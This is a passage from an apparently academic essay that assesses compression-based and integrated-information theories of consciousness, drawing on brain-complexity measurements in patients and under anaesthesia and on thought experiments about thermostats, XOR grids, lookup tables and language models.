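| Vegetative state (awake, but showing only reflexes) | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
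| Minimally conscious state (some purposeful behaviour) | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware, but able to move only the eyes) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Healthy people's PCI scores when awake do not overlap with their scores when asleep or anaesthetised. The two locked-in patients scored like healthy people, although they could barely move. One volunteer in REM sleep scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking. These cases suggest that PCI is more closely related to experience than to the ability to respond.

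### The cut-off of 0.31

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues looked for a cut-off in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) by measuring PCI in 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. A value of 0.31 separated all the conscious conditions from all the unconscious ones. This perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the value that worked best for these people. A better test was to apply it to patients who could not communicate, where it classed 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state as conscious.

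Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test in Moscow with analysts who did not know the diagnoses. PCI was above 0.31 in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and in 4 of 11 patients who showed only reflexes. Six months later, one of those four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the outcome of the fourth was not available. A high PCI in an unresponsive patient could therefore reveal hidden consciousness or be a false alarm, and there are too few cases so far to say how often each happens. Even so, PCI detects consciousness in individual patients much better than most brain measures do.

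### Recent results from 2025 and 2026

Ketamine is a good test because people under a full dose do not respond but often report vivid dreams afterwards. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues, 2026) compares three anaesthetics, with five volunteers each. PCI stayed in its waking range under ketamine but fell under xenon and propofol, after which the volunteers reported no experience. The values came from earlier experiments, so this is more a new analysis than a new test.

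Propofol gives a different result when researchers wake people repeatedly. In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) sedated 20 volunteers so deeply that it took a shout and a hard squeeze of the shoulder to rouse them. Over 52 awakenings, the volunteers reported an experience 24 times and no experience 5 times, and gave no usable answer the other 23 times. The researchers used PCI-ST, a variant of PCI that is easier to calculate and has a different scale. It fell from an average of 53.6 awake to 22.1 under sedation, as expected. But within sedation it averaged 21.7 before reports of experience and 27.3 before reports of none. A measure of experience should show the opposite pattern, though the difference is not statistically significant.

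Five reports of no experience are too few to show that PCI-ST can't distinguish dreaming from not dreaming. The recordings also ended at least a minute before each awakening, so a dream might have started later. It is harder to dismiss that 24 of the 29 usable answers reported experience, all from a state with low scores. Propofol impairs memory, so volunteers questioned only after the drug wears off may have forgotten their dreams. If so, some of the "unconscious" recordings behind the usual picture came from people who were having experiences.

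Measuring PCI takes a magnetic stimulator and a lot of analysis, so researchers have also applied Lempel–Ziv complexity to spontaneous brain activity. This is less reliable. In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) found that Lempel–Ziv scores separated waking from propofol anaesthesia in all five people, but the scores for waking and xenon overlapped in two of five. PCI separated the same conditions without error.

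### Compressing and being compressible

The 2013 study measured how much the researchers' computer could compress the brain's response, not how much the brain itself had compressed anything. Maguire and colleagues nonetheless list it among the evidence for "data compression carried out by the brain".

Maguire and Maguire want to measure how much compression a brain carries out, which would require comparing the size of the data it takes in with the size of the description it forms. PCI measures neither. The magnetic pulse gives the brain no sight or sound to summarise, and the table of 0s and 1s records where the response spread, not what the brain stored.

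A signal's compressibility does not show how much compression went into producing it. A recording of hiss and the output of a good file compressor both hardly compress, but the microphone compressed nothing, while the file compressor removed the regularities from its input. A forecaster who reduces a day of satellite images to the word "rain" and repeats it every hour has compressed a huge amount of data, yet a recording of her forecasts would shrink to almost nothing.

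The Maguires could reply that an awake brain, like a better file compressor, removes more regularities from its data than a sleeping one. Its signals should then look more random, which is the direction that Casali and colleagues found. This is possible, but it needs separate evidence that sleeping brains compress less, and Schmidhuber thinks that an agent might use sleep to improve its compressor. The reply also assumes that the response to a magnetic pulse resembles the brain's compressed code, but PCI would be just as high if the response were varied for some other reason.

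### Noise and the digits of pi

Like Kolmogorov complexity, Lempel–Ziv complexity is highest for random noise. A table filled by coin flips would have a PCI of about 1, far above the highest waking value of 0.67. Varley, Craig and colleagues (2020), in *Fractal dimension of cortical functional connectivity networks*, object that this makes it a poor notion of complexity for a brain, because a brain that produced only noise could hardly do anything, let alone be conscious. They favour the entropic brain hypothesis, on which consciousness occurs between order and randomness. If that is right, higher Lempel–Ziv complexity goes with more consciousness only up to a point.

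PCI has some protection against noise. Casali and colleagues averaged over many pulses and counted only activity that the pulses reliably caused, which removes most random fluctuations. Measures of spontaneous activity don't have this protection, so a rise in their scores may reflect either richer processing or more noise.

Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023) point out in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* that Lempel–Ziv programs also miss every kind of structure except repetition. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a Lempel–Ziv program compresses them no better than coin flips. A high score therefore shows only that the program found little repetition, though a low score is good evidence of regularity. Zenil and colleagues add that such programs are useless for strings of a few dozen symbols, because the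 compressed file is often longer than the original.

### Psychedelics

Researchers found higher Lempel–Ziv complexity in the brain activity of people who had taken LSD, psilocybin or a modest dose of ketamine than in normal waking life, which they had assumed was the most complex state. According to *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness*, the increase was larger in people who described a more intense experience. *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy* counts five studies of the brain's electrical or magnetic activity that found an increase under psychedelics.

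Other measurements do not fit this pattern. Brain scans that track blood oxygen showed greater spatial complexity under LSD but not under psilocybin. *Short- and long-term modulation of rat prefrontal cortical activity* reports that psilocybin lowered the Lempel–Ziv complexity of firing in the prefrontal cortex of rats. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* found no significant change in people's PCI after psilocybin. So a drug that can raise the complexity of spontaneous activity may leave the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse about the same.

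If the complexity of spontaneous brain activity measured how conscious someone is, a person would be more conscious on LSD than sober. Some people who have taken LSD would agree, but the drug may make experience stranger without making people more conscious, and complexity scores can't show which is right. The compression conjecture can't either. A brain on LSD may detect fewer regularities than usual and so compress less, which would make it less conscious. Or it may find patterns it normally ignores and so compress more. The Maguires don't say how compression should show up in a recording, so a rise or a fall in complexity could fit their theory equally well.

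Integrated information theory (IIT) has a similar difficulty. *Restructuring consciousness* argues that each part of the brain should specify less about its causes and effects under psychedelics, even though entropy rises. But it acknowledges that the effect on integrated information as a whole is hard to predict.

### Can simple models produce complex signals?

Ruffini's Kolmogorov theory (KT) directly addresses the direction of the finding. According to *An algorithmic information theory of consciousness*, brains that run compressive models to track data can produce signals that look complex but have a hidden order. Someone watching a busy street may use quite simple rules, such as that cars keep to their lanes and people walk around obstacles. But the positions of the cars and people change constantly, so brain activity that tracks them will vary too.

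The changing street matters in this explanation because a brain that only unpacked its models, as a computer unpacks a zip file, should produce activity that compresses well. Wiese points out that such unpacking adds only redundancy.

Bajwa and colleagues found that spontaneous Lempel–Ziv complexity averaged 0.325 in volunteers with their eyes open and 0.309 with their eyes closed, which fits KT's explanation because there is less to track with eyes closed. But Casali and colleagues found that PCI was the same with eyes open or closed, and it stays high under ketamine, when people track very little of their surroundings. Ruffini could say that the pulse disturbs models that keep running without much input, as they do in dreams. KT would then need a reason other than tracking data why models running on their own give varied responses.

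It is also hard to find a prediction here that only KT makes. Casali and colleagues designed PCI to detect both the integration and the variety that IIT requires, so IIT also predicts that PCI should fall in dreamless sleep, as does the entropic brain hypothesis. *Kolmogorov Theory References (with Abstract Summaries)* lists a 2022 paper that derives markers of experience from criticality, the border between order and disorder, but the entropic brain hypothesis also places consciousness there. Sarasso and colleagues (2021) hope that complexity measures will help supporters of different theories exchange ideas on common empirical ground. The measures are useful for that, but they cannot show which theory is right when the theories predict the same results.

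KT's most distinctive claim is that conscious brain activity looks complex but has a short description. This should distinguish it from noise, which has no short description, and from the slow waves of deep sleep, which look simple. A Lempel–Ziv program cannot test the claim, because it would give noise and the digits of pi much the same score. A method that could find structure beyond repetition might detect the difference. A 2023 study of LSD in Ruffini's bibliography used such a method, the block decomposition method, alongside a Lempel–Ziv one. Both measures tracked the "temperature" of a model fitted to the brain scans, which represents how disordered the activity is. The same would happen if LSD just made brain activity noisier, so the result does not show that the activity has the short description KT predicts.

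### What a correlate can support

If consciousness is compression, neither can occur without the other. Recordings could therefore refute the identity by showing that a conscious person's brain compressed nothing, or that an unconscious person's brain compressed as much as it did when the person was conscious. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) cannot show either, because it does not measure how much a brain compresses.

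Even a perfect correlation between consciousness and compression would not rule out a third factor behind both, and the study by Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues suggests a candidate. In a system at thermodynamic equilibrium, the spontaneous fluctuations determine how the system will respond to a push. The researchers estimated how far each brain departs from this rule. In their 15 volunteers, the departure correlated with PCI at 0.84 and separated the states just as well. The same data therefore support the inference that consciousness is a matter of being far from equilibrium as well as they support the inference from PCI that it is a matter of compression.

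*Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness* describes a 2021 experiment on macaques in which a stand-in for integrated information identified the animals' state better than entropy did. This favours integration as a marker of consciousness, but a marker can work well without being the thing it marks, as a fever can be a good sign of infection.

Studies that rely on what people say also risk finding the correlates of reporting an experience rather than of having it. In *Feedback information transfer in the human brain reflects bistable perception*, Canales-Johnson, Beerendonk and colleagues (2023) had people watch moving stripes that look sometimes like one object and sometimes like two. When people pressed a button to report each change, signals at the front of the brain became more varied before they saw two objects. When people only watched, and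 the researchers inferred the changes from eye movements, this link disappeared. The experience changed in both conditions, so the variety of the frontal signals went with reporting it.

These recordings best support the fairly modest conclusion that, in humans, a varied and widespread response to a pulse is a good sign of consciousness, while a simple response is a less reliable sign of its absence. An advocate of the identity claim would still have to show that it explains something about experience that a correlation alone does not.

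## Which systems would these theories count as conscious?

Brain recordings come mostly from people, and everybody believes that people can be conscious. The theories also apply to machines, where their verdicts conflict with common sense and with each other. The table below applies each theory's conditions to six systems. The theorists have discussed only some of these cases, so several of the verdicts in the table are inferences.

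| System | Compression conjecture | Schmidhuber | Kolmogorov theory (KT) | Integrated information theory (IIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File compressor | Slightly conscious | No, it has no symbol for itself | No, it has no goals or planner | Negligible on an ordinary computer |
| Toilet rolls that compress as a brain does | As conscious as the brain | Yes, while the self-symbol is active | Yes | Depends on how the rolls affect one another |
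| Thermostat | Slightly, if at all | No | Yes, minimally | Negligible |
| Large grid of logic gates | No | No | No | Yes, with no upper limit |
| Lookup table that answers like a person | No | No | No, its model compresses nothing | No, if signals run only forwards |
| Language model that only predicts text | Yes | No | No | Negligible on an ordinary computer |

An odd conclusion, such as that a thermostat is conscious, does not refute a theory, because nobody can check directly whether a thermostat feels anything. The conclusion is more damaging if it contradicts something else the theorist believes, or if the theorist dismisses common sense in this case but relies on it in another.

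### BZip2 and the toilet rolls

Maguire and Maguire write that an object is conscious if and only if it carries out compression. This would include BZip2, a common program for shrinking files. They accept that any such system is conscious "to some extent", but think the extent is tiny for a program that finds only simple repetitions.

It is hard to believe that BZip2 is conscious, but a trace of consciousness in it would be hard to tell from none. The bigger problem is that the Maguires deny that a chair is conscious partly because it stores no memories for later use and forms no theory of itself. BZip2 also keeps nothing from one file to the next and has no theory of itself. If consciousness requires memory and a self-model, then it is a special kind of compression, and the claim that there is no meaningful distinction between the two is false. The Maguires can keep equating them only by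 accepting that BZip2 is conscious.

The Maguires also accept that windmills, beer cans or toilet rolls would be conscious if somebody arranged them to carry out a brain's compression. If one roll stood in for each neuron and took a second to do what the neuron does in a thousandth of a second, the rolls would need almost 17 minutes to get through one second of a person's mental life. The Maguires admit that this conclusion is unsatisfying, but they reply that no particular roll would be conscious, only the whole system, which holds the hypothesis that it is a single self.

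This is a fair reply, since no single neuron seems to be conscious either. The example sounds silly mainly because of the cardboard and the slowness, and neither is obviously relevant to experience. Ruffini has to accept the same verdict, because he allows an agent's parts to be transistors, proteins or pencil-and-paper rules.

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, give a reason for rejecting such verdicts other than their silliness. They argue that a computer simulation of a brain would not be conscious as we are, just as a simulation of a giant star does not bend space around the computer. In IIT, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. An attendant who moved the rolls one at a time according to a list could reproduce the brain's compression without reproducing its pattern of causes. But a simulated calculator really does add, so the analogy works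 only if consciousness is more like mass than like arithmetic, which the Maguires deny.

### Ruffini's thermostat

KT requires an agent to have a model, an objective and a planner. Ruffini finds all three in a simple thermostat. Its model has two states, "cold" and "OK". Its objective ranks OK above cold, and its planner switches the heating on when the state is cold and off when it is OK. On the Kolmogorov Theory site, he calls this proof that the class of agents is not empty, and says the only remaining question is how rich a particular agent is. A rock does not qualify, even if someone can interpret its changing states as the steps of a program.

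The thermostat does prove that something fits Ruffini's definition of an agent, though not that whatever fits it has experiences.

It is easier to accept that simple systems are conscious if consciousness comes in degrees. Tononi and Koch grant a little experience to a photodiode with a memory element, and compare it with matter one degree above absolute zero, which still contains a little heat. Even Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and one of IIT's best-known critics, thinks it would be fine for a theory to count simple devices as slightly conscious.

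However, KT has trouble giving the thermostat a *low* score. The thermostat's model reduces countless readings to two states, covers everything its sensor registers and is nearly always right, so it scores well on structure, breadth and realism, as does the model of a person in a plain white room. Ruffini wants the thermostat at the bottom of the scale, so this is a fault in KT's grading, even for someone who accepts that thermostats have some slight feeling.

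### Aaronson's circuits

Aaronson (2014) objects that IIT implies some simple systems are far more conscious than people. *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* describes a system that holds a list of numbers and replaces them all at each step. A miniature version holds two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 4, and replaces them with the remainders of a + b and a + 2b after division by 5.

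Aaronson measures integration by separating the two numbers and calculating how much each affects the other's replacement. If b stays fixed and a varies at random, a + 2b takes all five values equally often, giving log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If a stays fixed and b varies at random, a + b also takes all five values equally often, giving another 2.32 bits. The total is 4.64 bits, the most that two such numbers could give.

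The same trick works for lists of any length. The rule treats the old numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates its value at different points, so every part of the new list depends as much as possible on every part of the old one. After a small change to make Φ well defined, Aaronson finds that Φ equals half the information the system contains. With about 10^14 numbers, which existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates polynomials, as CD and DVD players do to repair errors from scratched discs.

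Because real circuits have limited wiring, Aaronson also considers expander graphs, networks in which each gate has only a few connections (three, for instance) but any group of gates connects to a larger group on the other side. He is confident that these would also have a high Φ, and that they are not conscious. Tononi and Koch hold that a circuit whose signals run only forwards has a Φ of zero, but Aaronson can avoid this by feeding the output back in as the next input.

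### Tononi accepts the grid

In *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*, a 14-page reply that Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014), Tononi accepted that an expander would be conscious and added that a flat square grid of XOR gates would be too. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, had already calculated that a square XOR grid with n gates on each side has n bits of integrated information (Φ). A grid of a million gates therefore has 1,000 bits, and Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger. Cutting the million-gate grid in half severs about 1,000 links, while cutting a single line of a million gates severs only one, so the line has almost no Φ.

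Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense, as Copernicus did. Aaronson replied that if a new thermometer shows boiling water to be colder than ice, we should reject the thermometer, because boiling water is part of what we mean by "hot". Similarly, he takes "conscious" to refer to something that people have more of than DVD players.

This reply works well for people, since a theory on which no person was ever conscious would not be a theory of consciousness. It is weaker for DVD players. We can touch both ice and boiling water, but nobody knows from experience that DVD players aren't conscious. Someone who suspects that a DVD player is conscious is probably wrong, but has not misunderstood the word "conscious" in the way that someone who suspects that boiling water is cold has misunderstood "cold".

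Aaronson's point about the cerebellum is stronger. Tononi counts it as a success that IIT predicts little integration in the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons but hardly affects our consciousness when surgeons remove it. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own. If we can't use common sense to show that a grid is unconscious, we can't use it to show that the cerebellum is either.

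Tononi could answer that patients' reports do show that the cerebellum contributes little to *their* consciousness, and that IIT explains this. But that supports IIT only as a theory of which parts of a brain contribute to a person's experience. Tononi and Koch argue that going further is justified because scientists routinely test a theory in clear cases and then extrapolate to remote ones. Nobody has calculated Φ for a brain, though, so the clear cases have tested the general idea that consciousness needs integration, not the formula that gives the grid its enormous score.

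Tononi also tried to make the idea of a conscious grid more intuitive. Even someone staring at a blank wall is aware of many places and of how they relate to each other, as left or right, near or far. He argued that something physical must specify these relations and that a grid can do this, whether its gates are on or off. Aaronson replied that the points on a rope also have a definite order, yet IIT assigns almost no consciousness to a line of gates.

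Barrett and colleagues offer a more modest defence, concluding that a grid whose gates are all inactive has a high Φ but only a minimal form of consciousness, however large it grows. The grid's state never changes, so the contents of its experience don't change either. Those contents would be only an empty space, with no objects and no sense of time.

This makes the grid much less alarming, but it conflicts with Tononi and Koch's view that Φ measures how much consciousness a system has, because a grid could have a higher Φ than a person and still be only minimally conscious. Barrett and colleagues accept that the grid casts doubt on the usefulness of Φ, but not on the rest of IIT. Their defence also covers only inactive grids, while Aaronson's circuits can keep changing state.

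The grid of XOR gates is not a counterexample to the compression conjecture, because passing bits around the grid doesn't compress them. Error-correcting codes don't compress data either, since they add redundancy so that a player can recover the data from a damaged disc. IIT therefore counts the grid as conscious while the Maguires' theory does not.

### Fagan's measure and the giant table

A large enough lookup table, which stores a ready-made answer to every question, could behave like an intelligent person without working anything out. The Maguires' theory implies that such a table is unconscious, since it compresses nothing. Tononi and Koch similarly conclude that circuits without feedback are unconscious because their Φ is zero, even though they could imitate a person's behaviour for a limited time.

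Fagan (2026), in *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, tries to put the difference into numbers. His "operational consciousness" is

κ = W / I,

where W is the amount of successful output that a system produces over some period, and I is the amount of information it must store to produce it.

A lookup table for adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 must cover 10,000 possible questions. If each answer takes three digits, the table stores 30,000 digits. A short adding program might take up the equivalent of 100 digits. After answering 1,000 questions, each system has produced 3,000 digits, so the table scores 3,000/30,000, or 0.1, and the program scores 3,000/100, or 30. If the numbers go up to 999 and each answer takes four digits, the table needs 4,000,000 digits. After 1,000 questions, it scores 0.001, and the program, still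 the equivalent of 100 digits, scores 40.

Fagan's arithmetic is right, but the measure was defined to give this result. κ divides by the size of the store, so a system with an enormous store must score low. Fagan writes that the difference between the two systems is what the metric "is meant to capture". If we renamed κ "storage efficiency", every step of the argument would still hold, but nobody would think it showed anything about experience. To discover that tables are less conscious, we would need an independent sign of consciousness to check κ against.

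The measure also gives strange results because W keeps growing. A table that has answered a million questions scores 100, more than the program scored after its first thousand. A pocket calculator left running long enough could outscore a mathematician at arithmetic. Fagan could reply that κ is meant for comparing systems over the same period, and that his note is only a first step towards studying risks from AI. That would be a reasonable use of κ, but calling it a measure of consciousness would then add nothing.

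Fagan applies the measure to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. A book with a reply for every possible message resembles the table, and a short set of reusable rules resembles the program. But Searle's objection was that the man follows rules without understanding Chinese, and he still wouldn't understand it with a shorter rulebook.

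Tables and programs may not always differ in kind. Ruffini's thermostat is a table with two rows, one turning the heat on when it is cold and the other turning it off when the temperature is OK, and KT counts it as an agent. KT can exclude a giant table of conversation because the table's model compresses nothing, but then some change between two rows and trillions must remove the experience.

Defenders of compression theories could also point out that nobody will ever build the giant table. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 strings of 20 words, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real system that converses well must exploit the regularities of language. Compression is therefore a good practical sign that a talking machine understands, but it does not show whether a machine that understands also feels anything.

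### Language models take the Maguires' test

Language models do very well on the Maguires' test of intelligence, which is to predict English at about one bit per letter. The Maguires claimed that nobody could cheat on this test because only a deep system could do well, and they also used depth to measure consciousness.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that training a model to predict text minimises the average number of bits needed to encode each token. Paired with a coding program, the model becomes a compressor.

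The best public test is a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The Hutter Prize pays people for shrinking it, within limits on computing time and memory, and counts the size of the program that restores the text. The Large Text Compression Benchmark uses the same file with looser limits. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) gives the sizes for gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and for the benchmark's leader in September 2026:

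| Compressor | Size in millions of bytes | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 323 | 2.58 |
| People, at the rate Maguire and colleagues used | 120 | 0.96 |
| fx2-cmix, which won the Hutter Prize in October 2024 | about 110 | 0.88 |
| tufazip, second on the benchmark in September 2026 | 105 | 0.84 |
| fx2-cmix-transformer, first on the benchmark | 97 | 0.78 |

Three programs now beat the human estimate, and newer entries such as *cmix-obias* build on *fx2-cmix*. The comparison with people is rough because the Wikipedia file contains formatting codes as well as English, and a program can learn a lot from a gigabyte of text. *StateSMix* (2026) reports that the related program cmix reaches 1.17 bits per character on only the first 100 megabytes, which is worse than the human estimate.

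A fairer comparison for a well-read person is a model trained on a large amount of text and then tested on a new document. *Llamazip* (2025) cites a result of 0.84 bits per character for a document that was probably not in the model's training data, although its own tests of a similar method averaged 2.07. Performance clearly depends on the text, but a language model can reach the human rate.

The test is also easier to cheat on than the Maguires thought. In *Nacrith*, Tacconelli (2026) compressed the 152 kilobytes of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 0.92 bits per character, 2.5 times better than bzip2. But the software needs about 500 megabytes of model weights, and the model may well have read the book during training. A program that had memorised *Alice* could reproduce it from a single instruction.

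The Hutter Prize closes this loophole by counting the program's size, so a large language model can beat every record and still not win (CoRecursive, *The Hutter Prize*). The program in *tufazip* (He, 2026) starts with only 4.33 megabytes of trained weights and keeps learning as it compresses. The decoder repeats the same learning, so the file doesn't need to include the final model. The program's score cannot come from a memorised copy of Wikipedia.

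So machines have reached the standard the Maguires set, using the kind of compression they wanted to measure. If the 2010 theory is right and the test measures what they said it does, some language models are about as conscious as people. *Information Capacity* (2025) also reports that larger models predict text more accurately, so under the theory they should be more conscious than smaller ones. Readers who doubt that language models are conscious will find this implausible, but that alone doesn't refute the theory, and the Maguires could accept the conclusion.

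Defenders of these theories could instead reply that a brain compresses data from a whole body, along with memories and its own behaviour, while a text predictor does much less. This is sensible, but it means that bits per letter do not measure consciousness and that the kind of compression matters as well as the amount. Schmidhuber and Ruffini already set conditions of this sort. Ruffini describes a language model by itself as a frozen modelling engine with no objective or planner. But if someone adds goals and a planning loop, the model becomes the core of an agent, and under KT it must then count as a candidate for experience.

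### Are language models only statistical?

A compression-based theory could also exclude language models on the grounds that they do not compress in the right way. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that learning to predict the next token captures statistical patterns, but does not by itself amount to Solomonoff's method of weighing every program that could have produced the data.

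Researchers tested 26 versions of language models on streams of digits produced by small programs, and compared them with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. Solomonoff's method mixes many predictors. A mixture that gives this simple code a weight of one tenth always assigns the data at least a tenth of the probability that the code does, so it can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5. Over 256 digits, the three best settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

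This is good evidence that these models approximate Solomonoff's method poorly on such data, but it does not cover every current system. Zenil and colleagues say that some newer systems, including Fable and Astra, also build explicit models of what produces their data and are no longer purely statistical.

A model's weights are a lossy summary of its training data, because nobody can recover all of the text from them. But a model paired with a coding program compresses new text losslessly, as *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) describes. Tufazip restores the Wikipedia file exactly.

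The argument also does not justify the Maguires' test, which was supposed to expose systems that rely on shallow statistics. The test cannot do that if a purely statistical model can predict English as well as people do. And if consciousness required something close to Solomonoff's method, people might not qualify either, since few of us could stay within 3.32 bits of a simple code on a stream of digits.

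## Can any experiment test a compression theory?

The theories disagree about thermostats, grids and lookup tables, but experiments may not be able to choose between them. No instrument measures experience directly, so experimenters rely on what people say and do. Several critics argue that this reliance makes whole families of theories impossible to test.

### Predictions and inferences

Suppose a researcher shows a cat's face to a volunteer's left eye and a red house to the right eye. The volunteer sees one picture at a time, switching every few seconds, and presses a button to report which one. The researcher infers the volunteer's experience from the button press, and uses a theory of consciousness to predict that experience from a brain recording. If the theory predicts the cat while the volunteer reports the house, that counts against the theory.

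Erik Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, writes the two steps as functions from observations O to possible experiences E:

pred: O → E and inf: O → E.

The theory decides which observations, such as brain activity, its predictions (pred) use. The inferences (inf) use reports and behaviour and should not depend on any theory. A single mismatch between the two might come from a slip of the finger, so the neuroscientist Hoel counts a theory as false only if the mismatches are systematic.

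Testing a compression theory in this way would require a measure of how much a brain compresses, which the perturbational complexity index does not provide. The arguments that follow would be a problem even with such a measure.

### Unfolding a network

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) criticises integrated information theory (IIT) and other theories in which consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another. In IIT, a network needs feedback to be conscious. But an engineer could remove the feedback and keep the behaviour. Suppose a network of 100 units takes 1,000 steps to respond to a picture. The engineer could build 1,000 copies of it in a row, with each copy passing its activity to the next instead of back to itself. The row would have 100,000 units, no feedback and the same response.

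The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field means measurements based on people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart unless it looks inside them.
4. We cannot assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because how the brain produces consciousness is what we want to find out.

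Doerig and colleagues conclude that a theory that requires feedback is false if the unfolded network is conscious, and outside science if its defenders insist that the network is unconscious even though it gives all the same reports.

In one thought experiment, a surgeon replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with an unfolded implant, which has no feedback connections. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient still says that she hears the rain. If she does hear it, hearing does not need feedback, but if she doesn't, her reports will never reveal the loss.

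An engineer could also insert a circuit with a very high Φ into an unfolded network, followed by another circuit that cancels its effect on the output. The network might then report seeing a cat while IIT implies that it is smelling ham.

Doerig and colleagues accept that Φ may still be a good marker of consciousness in people, because feedback lets a brain do more with fewer neurons and a brain has to fit inside a skull. They also exempt theories that define consciousness by what a system does rather than how it does it. Compression is hard to classify this way. It is what a file compressor does, since the output is the compressed file, but in a brain it is part of how speech and movement are produced. As a theory of brains, the compression conjecture is therefore open to the same kind of objection as IIT.

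### Should theories answer for networks nobody has built?

Some defenders of IIT replied that the theory starts from first-person experience, which each of us knows without measuring it. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answered in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that science can use experience only if it can be measured, and that we measure it only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. They added that if reports stay the same whatever Φ is, consciousness as IIT describes it has no effect on reports, so we could not trust reports of experience, including those on which IIT bases its axioms.

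In 2023 Usher, Negro and colleagues objected, in *When philosophical nuance matters*, that the unfolding argument would also make functionalism false or unscientific. Most functionalists think that a pain depends on its relations to other inner states as well as to inputs and outputs, and a system could copy the outputs without having those inner states. Only behaviourism, which ignores inner states, would escape the argument. Usher and colleagues propose testing theories first on people, using neural and first-person evidence as well as behaviour, rather than on systems very different from us.

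Francesco Ellia argues in *IIT an empirically testable solution to the mind body problem* that the unfolding argument commits its supporters to a radical functionalism that is unfit for assessing consciousness in the clinic. This is a practical problem because a patient who cannot move or speak has almost no outputs. Casali and colleagues examined such patients' brains with a measure they had first checked on people who could report their experiences.

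*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly argues that matching outputs are not enough in the case of machines. The right parts must also respond in the right way when somebody intervenes on them.

Testing on people first is reasonable, since scientists usually start with the cases they can check. But no result in people can show whether an unfolded network is conscious. If two theories agree about every person and disagree about unfolded networks, tests on people cannot distinguish them, and we have to choose on other grounds, such as simplicity. The unfolding argument therefore shows that reports cannot settle whether an unfolded network is conscious, but not that IIT is wrong about it.

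### Replacing a program with the shortest one

Hoel and the mathematician Johannes Kleiner had already extended the argument from networks to any replacement that keeps the outputs the same. In his later paper, Hoel uses Kolmogorov's idea of the shortest program to extend it to theories about computation. Let f be the function from a system's inputs to its outputs, N the program the system actually runs, and S the shortest program that computes f. The argument then runs as follows:

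1. S exists for every computable f, and depends only on f.
2. N and S give the same outputs, so an experimenter infers the same experiences from both.
3. If a theory predicts different experiences for N and S, at least one prediction conflicts with the inferences, and the theory is false.
4. If a theory always predicts the same for both, we can work out its prediction from S without knowing anything about N. The prediction then depends only on f, as the inferences do. Hoel concludes that they can never disagree, so no result could count against the theory. He calls such a theory trivial.

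Hoel's standard example of a trivial theory is the claim that anything that acts conscious is conscious. The theory's prediction is the same as what the experimenter has already inferred from the behaviour.

S also depends on the choice of computer, but we can fix that choice in advance. Step 4 has a more serious problem, because two things can depend on the same facts and still disagree. Suppose a theory says that a system is conscious if and only if it can multiply. The theory bases its predictions only on outputs, and it implies that a toddler, who cannot multiply, is not conscious. But the toddler cries when hurt, so the theory is false and therefore not trivial.

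Hoel partly deals with this in a later paper, *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026). He allows that predictions and inferences may use different behaviour, but says that a theory is still trivial if the difference between them is arbitrary. That claim is weaker, and it has to be checked separately for each theory.

### Three ways to count compression

Hoel applies the argument directly to compression. A network with one layer of units between its input and its output could add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 in two ways. The layer could have 10,000 units, one for each possible pair of numbers, or a single unit that adds the inputs. A theory that bases consciousness on compression has to rate these two networks differently because the smaller one is more compressed, even though both give the same sums. Hoel concludes that such a theory is false.

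The Maguires' 2010 theory faces this problem if it counts the compression a system achieves, because it then implies that a person is conscious and a lookup table with the same outputs is not. The Maguires could reply that the table's reports are not evidence of experience, because the table only reads them out. Hoel could not easily object, since he also thinks a lookup table is unconscious whatever it outputs. The Maguires might even accept that their theory is untestable, since they have argued that nobody could ever validate a complete theory of consciousness.

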